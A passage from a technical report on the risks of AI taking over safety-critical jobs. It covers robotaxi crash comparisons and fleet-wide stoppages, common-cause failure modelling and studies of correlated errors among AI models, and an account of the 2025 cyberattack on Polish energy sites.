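Driverless taxis are the clearest case so far of AI taking over a safety-critical job from people. The grid, rail and trading failures described above involved conventional programs, whereas a driverless taxi relies on trained models to recognise other road users and predict what they will do. Nobody sits behind the wheel, although remote staff answer the software's requests for help in unclear situations. The cars have driven far enough for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers, which nobody can yet do for an AI agent in a grid control room.

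### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo, a sister company of Google, publishes a running comparison of its own crashes with those of human drivers. The edition with data through June 2026 covers 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Estimated crashes avoided |
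|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |

The biggest gains were at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected for human drivers. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

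Mueller and colleagues expected better perception and unimpaired driving to prevent a third of crashes. Waymo's 82% reduction is well above that, but the two figures cover different sets of crashes.

Waymo's crash records are hard to compare with those of human drivers because Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, while most human crash data come from police reports. Its researchers therefore focused on crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags, which both kinds of record capture fairly well. For the human baseline, they used police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since dense areas have more crashes.

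They also raised the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. Waymo made no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

The fair comparison for Waymo's crash rate is the rate per human driver, because Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. National statistics usually count crashes, so comparing Waymo with them would make it look almost twice as bad as it is.

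### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo assessed its own safety record, but its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and the crash reports are public and compulsory, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that files such reports, which requires no mileage figures. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, although a mix of crash types can't show how often crashes happen.

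Insurance claims provide another check. Swiss Re, a reinsurer working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers generally, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. Modern safety equipment in Waymo's cars therefore explains little of the difference.

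It is harder to account for which drivers the cars replace. The baseline covers all drivers in the area, including drunk ones and teenagers, but a driverless taxi often replaces a working taxi driver. Waymo says that no public data exist for taxi and ride-hailing drivers across the same range of outcomes. If those drivers crashed half as often as the average, the reduction in injury crashes compared with them would be about 64%. That would still be large, but the choice of baseline can matter a lot even with very good data.

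The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars are restricted to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The five areas get hardly any snow. The researchers could not adjust for the time of day, which affects crash rates.

Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58. Even allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably at least 85%. The published comparison doesn't separate deaths, which are rarer still, from serious injuries.

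The most important gap for this report is that the comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. That is fair, because police records also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. But if a taxi stops in the road and a van swerves around it and hits a cyclist, the crash doesn't count toward the taxi's crash rate. The comparison also leaves out blocked streets, even those blocked for an hour.

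### San Francisco, December 2025: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They sometimes also send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road, adding to the congestion. The company eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It did not say how many cars had waited or for how long.

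The power cut came from outside the taxi service, but it led to a stoppage because the remote staff were overloaded. On an ordinary day, requests for help from different cars are mostly unrelated, so a small team can serve many cars. The outage meant the whole fleet needed help with the same problem on the same afternoon. A human taxi driver at a dark signal might have hesitated or made a mistake, but wouldn't have had to wait for permission to proceed.

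Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. That success was misleading, because a queue can stay short until requests arrive faster than staff can handle them, and then grow very quickly. Waymo blamed the city's gridlock mainly on the outage itself. The company has an interest in that view, but so many failed traffic lights would have caused serious delays even without driverless cars.

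### Wuhan, March 2026: a fault with no published explanation

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, the first reports came in that driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the local fleet had more than 1,000 cars. Police told reporters that at least 100 had stopped, or up to a tenth of the fleet. Nobody has explained publicly why the others did not stop, or how many of them were on the road at the time.

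One passenger was stuck on an elevated ring road, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. According to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, the passenger's calls to customer service went unanswered, and after half an hour he heard a recorded message attributing the problem to a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. Other drivers rear-ended some of the stationary taxis, though police reported no injuries.

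The only official explanation is a "system failure". Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its investigation's findings. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company had still not disclosed the cause.

The most plausible account is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers and stopped, as they were programmed to do. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought this more likely than a fault in the driving software, and iFeng's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) treats it as established. If so, a central fault caused the stoppage, and the cars may still have been able to drive. The stranded passenger's taxi left the main carriageway once the emergency call system responded, which fits this explanation.

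Stopping is a good response on a railway because the signalling holds back the next train, but on a ring road a stopped taxi depends on the next driver noticing it. Pulling over to the side of the road is safer, but the car then has to keep driving for a while without help. A draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed in June, would require a car that loses its connection or remote help to deal with the situation by itself, according to iFeng.

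The effects spread beyond the cars that stopped. Baidu suspended its whole Wuhan service, and passengers could not hail a car again until August, and then only in some outer districts. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reports that local officials said in November that the cars were doing road tests to prepare for a phased return. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) describes a national halt to new permits that also affected Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that China was issuing permits again by late July.

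The regulator stopped the rivals from expanding even though their cars had not failed. A city that buys from several suppliers to avoid a shared fault may therefore still have all of them suspended at once.

### San Francisco, November 2026: stopping before the trouble starts

Heavy rain flooded San Francisco streets on 18 November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists one Waymo that blocked a flooded intersection and another that broke down elsewhere. The company had followed the forecast and already reduced the number of cars on the road, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the next week Waymo stopped rides before more storms arrived.

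The trigger was again outside the company's control, but there was no reported backlog of requests and no central fault. Waymo chose to stop most of the fleet to keep a few cars from getting stuck. That seems sensible for a taxi service, because people have other ways to travel. A grid company could not as easily withdraw its AI agent before a storm, because the control room is busiest during storms.

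Even for taxis, a pause can make travel less safe. Waymo's figures for San Francisco imply about six fewer injury crashes for every million miles. If passengers make the same trips in human-driven cars, the city loses that benefit during the pause, when the weather is bad.

### Correcting every car at once

Cars that share software can all fail in the same way, but the company can also fix them all together, whereas other drivers would learn little from a human driver's mistake. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because both misjudged how it would move. Waymo updated its whole fleet within about a month and recalled the old software the following February.

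After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo began sending all its cars software that takes account of regional outages, so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights have lost power. Conventional equipment can take much longer to correct. German grid companies, for example, had about two and a half years to change the settings on 315,000 solar installations.

That update both reduces risk and moves it. Fewer requests for confirmation mean shorter queues, but they also give people fewer chances to catch a car that has misread an intersection. The update may well be the right choice, given how many dark signals the cars crossed, but an assessor would want to see crash figures from the next outage before saying so.

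A fleet-wide fix also works only if engineers have understood the fault. On 11 November 2026, California's motor vehicle regulator, the DMV, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the cars had driven into the same closed construction area on Highway 101. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but the DMV found that its cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions.

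Waymo then paused all its freeway driving, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had already made the company halt freeway rides in California once that year. A single decision removed the danger in several states on the same day, which no regulator could achieve with human drivers. The crash comparison above does not cover these events because its human baseline excludes freeways.

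Correcting faults helps most when they first appear on a small scale. Engineers learned what to change from the towed-truck incident, which damaged two cars, before anything worse happened. In Wuhan, the first public sign of trouble was about a hundred cars stopping on one evening, so an update could only prevent a repeat.

### Injuries avoided and streets blocked

Waymo's cars drove up to 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At the rates in the comparison, that means about ten fewer injury crashes a week than human drivers would have had. As for the stoppages, police reported no injuries in Wuhan, and Waymo's account of the San Francisco power cut mentions none. The case for driverless taxis would be easy to make if only injuries mattered.

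Blocked streets cause a different kind of harm than crashes do, and they affect different people. Graham and Wiener would call this risk transformation. The injuries avoided are spread over months and several cities, and many of the people who benefit are passengers or others near the car. A stopped taxi delays everyone behind it, including people who never chose to use the service.

A ten-minute delay on a blocked street may matter little to most drivers but could be fatal for someone waiting for an ambulance. Waymo said it pulled its cars off the road in December partly to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles. By then the city was advising people to stay at home, so the cars were in the way on a day when the emergency services had less spare capacity.

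Injuries and blocked streets have no common measure, so the final decision has to weigh them against each other openly. So far, there is much better evidence on crashes than on large stoppages. Hundreds of millions of miles and about 180 injury crashes give a good estimate of the ordinary risk, but there have been only a few large stoppages, with different causes, in fleets that were still growing. Doubling the fleet would roughly double the number of injury crashes avoided, but it could more than double the harm from a stoppage, because twice as many stranded cars can block the detours as well.

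## Estimating how often copies of an AI fail together

Large stoppages are too rare for a company to measure how often they happen, so it has to estimate this from evidence it can collect sooner. Engineers faced the same problem with backup pumps and duplicate safety circuits long before AI. Their formulas also work for control rooms, but finding the right numbers to put into them is harder.

### Separate and shared failures

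The beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s, divides the failures of a group of identical units into those that affect only one unit and those that affect every unit at once. Beta is the fraction of failures that affect every unit.

Suppose a safety system has two channels, either of which can do the job, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together about once in a million demands. If a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, such as a design fault, both fail together about once in 10,000 demands (0.1 × 0.001), a hundred times as often. Adding a third channel would cut the independent figure to one in a billion but leave the shared figure at about one in 10,000.

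The beta-factor model assumes that the whole group fails whenever the shared cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide for users of reliability software. This assumption suits a faulty update that goes to every control room, but it is too pessimistic for a storm that confuses the agents in only four rooms out of ten. The alpha-factor model allows for partial failures by estimating what share of failure events hit exactly one unit, exactly two, and so on. Risk assessments for nuclear power plants mostly use this model or a similar one, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

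Nuclear engineers can estimate those shares from long records of equipment failures, but no such records exist for AI agents in control rooms. Where data are scarce, engineers often estimate beta from a checklist in the international standard IEC 61508, which scores the design of the equipment and how people operate it. The scores reflect experience with conventional equipment, so they are a poor guide to a trained model.

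### Correlation between sites

An assessor who can't separate shared causes from local ones can still measure how strongly failures go together. The correlation, r, is 0 when two sites fail independently and 1 when they always fail at the same time. If each site fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both sites fail if their failures are independent, and the second is what the correlation adds. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.5, the total is 0.0001 + 0.00495 = 0.00505, or about one in 200, which is about 50 times the chance under independence. If one site has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about 50%, rather than 1%.

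Better agents reduce joint failures less when failures at different sites are correlated. If each site failed a tenth as often, two sites with independent failures would fail together a hundredth as often, but with r = 0.5 they would still fail together about a tenth as often.

Researchers who combine the opinions of several judges often use a related formula, the effective number of independent judges:

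N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

When judges make independent errors, many of them cancel out in the average. Correlated errors cancel less, and the formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable. With r = 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to only about 2.

The correlation r describes pairs of control rooms, so it doesn't determine how often all ten fail together. Ten rooms with r = 0.5 won't necessarily all fail together as often as 1.8 independent rooms would, which is about once in 4,300 events if p = 0.01. Two imaginary fleets show how much the outcomes for all ten can differ when the correlation between pairs is the same.

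| | Failures hit one room or all ten | Failures hit five or six rooms at random |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given room fails | 1% | 1% |
| Correlation between any two rooms | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effective number of rooms | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Chance that all ten fail | About 1 in 200 | None |

The shortcut's estimate can also differ from real results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The nine models were worth 2.18 independent judges, which implies that all nine would be wrong on about 86 items. They were all wrong on 51, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent.

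When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Human annotators were more independent, with an effective number of 5.79. But people often disagreed with each other about these sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

### Programs that separate teams wrote

Before AI, engineers hoped to avoid shared software faults by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. Swedish State Railways controlled signals and points around Gothenburg with two programs, and turned the signals red if their results differed. This protects against a mistake in one program, but if both contain the same mistake, their results agree and the signals aren't turned red.

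The best-known test of whether separate teams make independent mistakes is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Students at two US universities wrote programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

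Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 handled more than 99.9% of the cases correctly. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed together. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers, who had worked separately, which parts had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million cases, against an expected 115. Using different programming languages often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs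 in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

Most of the failures came from one geometry calculation. The task called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same for some triangles, so a program with this mistake could pass the entry test. Other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. A control room's operating rules may contain similar ambiguities, and copies of an agent could all misread them in the same way.

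Errors also seem to be more alike in unusual situations. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain, compared with 72% on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Part of that rise may reflect the larger number of edge-case tests, which makes a given correlation easier to detect. Programs from the same model shared more failures than programs from different models, and the gap was wider on edge cases.

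### How alike are the errors of AI models?

Economists and computer scientists call it a "monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) traces the formal argument to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each organisation separately and still leave them all worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

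Control rooms could face the same conflict. Suppose the crews in ten rooms each mishandle 1% of emergencies, independently of one another, and an agent mishandles 0.5%. Each room's managers have a good reason to install the agent. But if all ten rooms install it and the copies always fail together, the chance that every room mishandles an emergency that reaches all of them rises from practically zero to one in 200.

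Cohen and colleagues also explain when repeating a training process won't produce a model with different weaknesses. Suppose a dangerous situation makes up one in 1,000 of the events a company has recorded, and the company trains an agent on 1,000 of them. The situation has a 37% chance of never appearing in that data. If it doesn't appear, every model trained on the data would lack an example of it, however many times the company repeated the training. With 3,000 records, the chance of missing it falls to 5%. The example assumes that the model can't learn about the situation any other way, which is too pessimistic for a model also trained on engineering textbooks.

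*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

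An assessor can't use that 60% as r in the formula for joint failure, because it measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. The figure is still useful because identical mistakes can add up. For example, two agents that respond badly to an overload may do more damage if they both send power to the same neighbouring line.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if employers had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of the gap is due to error. But applying to more employers helped applicants much less than it would have if the decisions had been independent.

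*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of the same model, which is closer to a control-room fleet. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, traded on the answers to questions with one right and one wrong option. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies were equivalent to about 1.5. The market was right 68% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70% of the time.

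The copies in the market could see its current price, which might have made them more alike. But when the researchers ran four small models separately, copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 between different models. Part of the similarity came from a common stage of training in which developers teach a model to favour the answers evaluators prefer. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

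These figures may be too high for other work, because the questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which models could learn from the same kinds of text. The study also covered only small and medium-sized models. It shows that identical copies need not behave identically. Software usually picks each word of a model's answer partly at random, and increasing this randomness lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy.

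*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation between models from different companies. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but the correlation was almost the same when Spiro excluded the questions that seemed most likely to be affected.

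The more serious problem is that Spiro measured error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. By this measure, two people who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, because their errors would be identical. The 0.77 correlation therefore reflects the unpredictability of the events as well as any weakness the models share. A fair comparison would need human forecasts on the same 568 questions, scored the same way.

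### What counts as independent?

The flaw in Spiro's measure is an example of a wider problem. Nikhil Garg and Manish Raghavan, who had worked on earlier monoculture papers, later questioned how much such measurements can show. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), they reanalysed the data from Kim and colleagues. When they allowed for some questions being harder than others, much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

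For example, suppose ten out of 100 emergencies are hard. Two agents handle all the easy ones correctly, and each independently fails half of the hard ones. Each agent then fails in 5% of emergencies, and both fail in 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent across all emergencies. r is 0.47 across all emergencies and zero among the hard ones. Both values are correct, but the first measures independence overall and the second measures independence at a given level of difficulty.

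Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough definition can make any set of results look independent. They also found that the result depends on which models are compared. When they included only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost vanished, because questions that all of those models got wrong simply looked hard. When they added models from other companies, some of these questions turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's models. A company that tests only copies of one agent would have the same problem, so it should also test human crews or unrelated models on the same emergencies.

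The objection matters less for infrastructure than for research on whether models think alike. Customers lose power when both control rooms fail, whatever the reason, so an estimate of total harm should count all joint failures without adjusting for difficulty. Difficulty does matter when comparing agents with people, who may also fail in the hardest emergencies, and when choosing a remedy. Replacing the model won't help, for example, if agents and people all fail because the instruments don't show what is happening.

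### What copies of an agent share

An assessor can look for shared causes before running any tests. The examples below are for the imaginary company with ten control rooms.

| What the copies share | How all ten rooms could fail | What the assessor should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Every copy misreads the same rare pattern of alarms | Which model each product uses, including products from other suppliers |
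| Instructions | Every copy waits too long because a rule about cutting off customers is ambiguous | Who writes the instructions, and which rooms use the same text |
| Updates | A faulty release reaches every room on the same night | Who can release an update, and when each room installs it |
| Data feeds | A wrong weather forecast leads every copy to the same bad plan | Where each feed originally comes from |
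| Hosting | A data centre fails and every copy stops | Which data centres and network links each room relies on |

Hosting failures usually stop the agents, while the other failures in the table can leave them running and making mistakes. The assessor should estimate the two kinds separately, because crews may notice a stopped agent quickly but take much longer to notice one that is confidently wrong.

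Some shared causes of failure lie outside the company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%, so a flaw in one company's model could affect many products. A supplier could also withdraw a model that many customers rely on, forcing them all to switch at about the same time. A company may not learn what its agents have in common by asking the firm that sold them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) notes that suppliers often keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks appear only when parts from different suppliers work together.

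Adding more copies does not reduce the risk from these shared causes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which local errors average out as the number of agents grows, but the risk from the model they share remains. The numbers are illustrative, so the mathematical model explains why the risk persists but does not estimate its size.

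Nagaraj and Lee also describe a shared cause of failure that would not show up in a list of components. If agents can see each other's decisions and tend to follow them, one agent's mistake can spread to the others even when nothing they share has failed. The danger grows if they follow each other more closely under stress. An assessor should therefore find out what the agents can see of each other's actions.

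### What carries over from conventional software

The failures of conventional automation are a good guide to how one fault can reach many places. Copies of an AI agent will share design faults, as the copies of FirstEnergy's alarm software did. A fault that does harm only in rare conditions can also stay hidden for years, as one did in the Washington metro's track circuit at Rosslyn.

The rate at which copies of a conventional program fail together is harder to apply to AI agents, because agents can adapt in ways that most conventional programs can't. Reed and colleagues describe an agent as choosing how to pursue the user's goal and being able to change its approach as new information arrives. An agent in place of Knight Capital's old code might have noticed that it had bought far more than customers wanted, and stopped. So a surprise that would make every copy of a conventional program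 fail may do no harm to a fleet of agents.

But copies of an agent may all adapt in the same way. If a major line fails and ten agents each look for spare capacity, they may all choose the same line and overload it. Copies can also share weaknesses that conventional programs lack. The swapped colours in Hansen and Lee's trading experiment misled language models but would not have affected a program that read only the numbers. Adaptability protects a fleet more when the copies receive different inputs than when the same unusual input reaches all of them.

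Agents can also change after installation, whereas a conventional program usually stays the same until someone changes it or its settings. Reed and colleagues cite a warning that an agent's behaviour may drift as it accumulates experience. This drift could make the copies less alike if each one adapts to its own area, but it would also make test results from installation day a less accurate description of the fleet over time.

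For these reasons, an assessor shouldn't borrow a value of beta from pumps or relays. The cautious starting point is to assume that if one copy fails on an unusual input, every copy that receives the same input will fail too, and to lower the estimate of beta only when tests justify it.

### Testing every site with the same emergencies

Ordinary acceptance tests measure how often one agent fails. Ross and colleagues point out that a model can do very well on every standard test and still add to the errors that a population of models shares, and they call for audits of the population as well. Such an audit could work as follows for a fleet of control rooms.

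1. **Define failure.** For each emergency, decide in advance which outcomes count, such as a line staying over its limit after the last time to decide.
2. **Collect emergencies that could reach every site.** These might include a regional storm, a delayed data feed, a sudden voltage rise or an instruction that conflicts with another. Some should come from the logged interventions in the human baseline, and some should be new. Keep them from the supplier, which could otherwise train the agent on them.
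3. **Run every copy.** Use each site's own settings and local data in a simulator, and repeat each emergency several times, because the same copy may respond differently on another run.
4. **Give the same emergencies to human crews.** Crews from different control rooms should work separately, with their usual displays and procedures.
5. **Count how many sites fail in each emergency.** Keep the full distribution as well as the average.
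6. **Look for the cause.** Change one shared part at a time, such as the instructions or a data feed, and see whether the copies still fail together.

For any two sites, Nogueira and colleagues compare the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance, which is the product of the two sites' failure counts divided by the number of tests. If two copies each fail 20 of 200 emergencies, they should share about two failures by chance. If they share 12, r is about 0.56, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. Following Jo and colleagues, the assessor should repeat the calculation separately for easy and hard emergencies to see how much of the overlap comes from difficulty.

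The fifth step matters most for tail risk. Suppose the imaginary company runs 100 emergencies, once each for simplicity, and gets the results below. The agents and the crews each fail 80 times out of 1,000, so their average error rates are the same.

| Sites that fail | Emergencies, human crews | Emergencies, AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 87 |
| One | 28 | 4 |
| Two to five | 20 | 2 |
| Six to nine | 0 | 1 |
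| All ten | 0 | 6 |

The agents got through many more emergencies than the crews without any failure, but every site failed in six of the agents' 100 tests. If about three emergencies like those tested reach the whole region each year, the agents would cause a total failure about once every five or six years (3 × 6% = 18% a year). With only 100 tests, the true interval could plausibly be from about three to 15 years. The crews never failed together, but 100 tests can't rule out a total failure as often as every 11 years or so.

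The calculation also depends on whether the test emergencies resemble real ones. Engineers tend to choose difficult cases, which makes the estimate too high if most real emergencies are milder. They can also miss the one condition that makes every copy fail, which makes the estimate too low. Reporting the results by type of emergency helps because the company can then apply a separate yearly frequency to each type.

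No test of this kind can show that total failure is extremely rare. To be 95% confident that all ten agents fail together in fewer than one emergency in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 representative emergencies without a total failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* likewise argues that, for conventional software, experiments can't establish the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need, and can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at those rates.

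Testing is much better at finding large shared weaknesses, which a company can then correct before installation. The company should repeat the test emergencies after every change to the model, instructions or data feeds, and add new ones each time, because copies of an agent that engineers have adjusted to pass the old tests may still share a weakness those tests missed.

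## Assessing whether one intrusion could reach every site

Testing agents on representative emergencies can't measure the risk of an attack, because an intruder doesn't pick situations at random. Suppose a certain combination of false readings makes every copy of an agent cut off power, and arises by accident once in 500 years. Someone assessing accidents could reasonably rank it near the bottom of the list. But an intruder who discovers the combination can produce it whenever it would do the most harm, and repeat it the next day if nobody has worked out what happened.

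Attacks, unlike storms, may become more common when ten control rooms start sharing one system, because a single success is now worth more to an attacker. A year without a visible attack after the change is weak evidence of safety, since intruders can spend months in a network before they do anything noticeable. An assessor therefore has to estimate how much effort an attack would take and how many sites it would reach.

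### Fifty operators or one account

If fifty sites each have an operator who can cut off the local supply, an attacker who wants to black out all fifty would have to deceive, bribe or threaten fifty people. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the attacker would succeed with about ten operators on average, and the chance of succeeding with at least half of them is about one in 500,000. The attempt would also be hard to keep secret. If each of the forty or so operators who refuse has a 10% chance of reporting the approach, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one does.

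Now suppose one account controls all fifty sites, and the attacker has the same 20% chance of taking it over. The average is still ten sites, but the attacker gets either all fifty or none.

This comparison leaves out that a company can protect one account much better than fifty people. If better protection cut the attacker's chance to 1%, the average number of sites reached would fall from ten to 0.5. This is the best security argument for centralising control. But attackers can try again, and access to all fifty sites gives them more reason to. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, fifty attempts have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the defenders notice the early ones and respond.

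The comparison also assumes that the fifty sites are separate. Sites run by people may already share a password or a supplier's remote access, and an attacker who has either doesn't need to deceive any operators. These shared means of access belong in the human baseline.

### Poland, 2025: many sites with the same weaknesses

On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The equipment they damaged was conventional. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, a national team that responds to cyberattacks, likens the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

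The substations that connect wind and solar farms to the grid usually have no staff, so engineers and grid companies manage them remotely. At every affected farm, engineers could log in over the internet with only a password, without a second check such as a code from a phone. The intruders erased the records that would have shown how they got in. CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry commonly reuse the same accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password could have opened many of them. Some of the login devices had also been vulnerable to known security flaws, in some cases for long periods.

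Once inside, the intruders found that much of the equipment still used default passwords. They damaged the controllers that link each farm to the grid company, so the company lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity, and the national grid remained stable. According to analyses that CERT Polska cites, it would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

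There is no evidence that the intruders used a single account to get into all 30 farms. The farms had the same weaknesses, so the same approach kept working, and the intruders seem to have automated at least part of the damage. Some control computers had a different administrator password. The intruders tried to guess it, failed, and left those computers undamaged.

The large heat plant did better because the company's security software detected and blocked the intruders' attempt to wipe its computers in December. CERT Polska found signs of intruders there going back to March, but could not fully confirm that the same people were responsible throughout.

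### From a wind farm to a heat plant

A fourth target came to light later. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack the same morning on a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Investigators needed more than three months to work out that the intruder had come in through a wind farm.

The wind farm and the heat plant both had equipment on a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with its sites. The network's settings let any device on it contact any other. From the wind farm, the intruder reached a heat plant controller that still had its default password. The intruder explored the plant's systems for about a week, then shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system.

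Although outsiders can't reach a private network from the internet, these settings made the heat plant only as secure as the least protected site on the network. An inventory of the plant's failure modes would probably have left out a break-in at a wind farm. CERT Polska found in surveys that such settings were common in Poland, and it believes they are widespread in other countries too. It advises companies to trust a network that someone else controls no more than they trust the internet.

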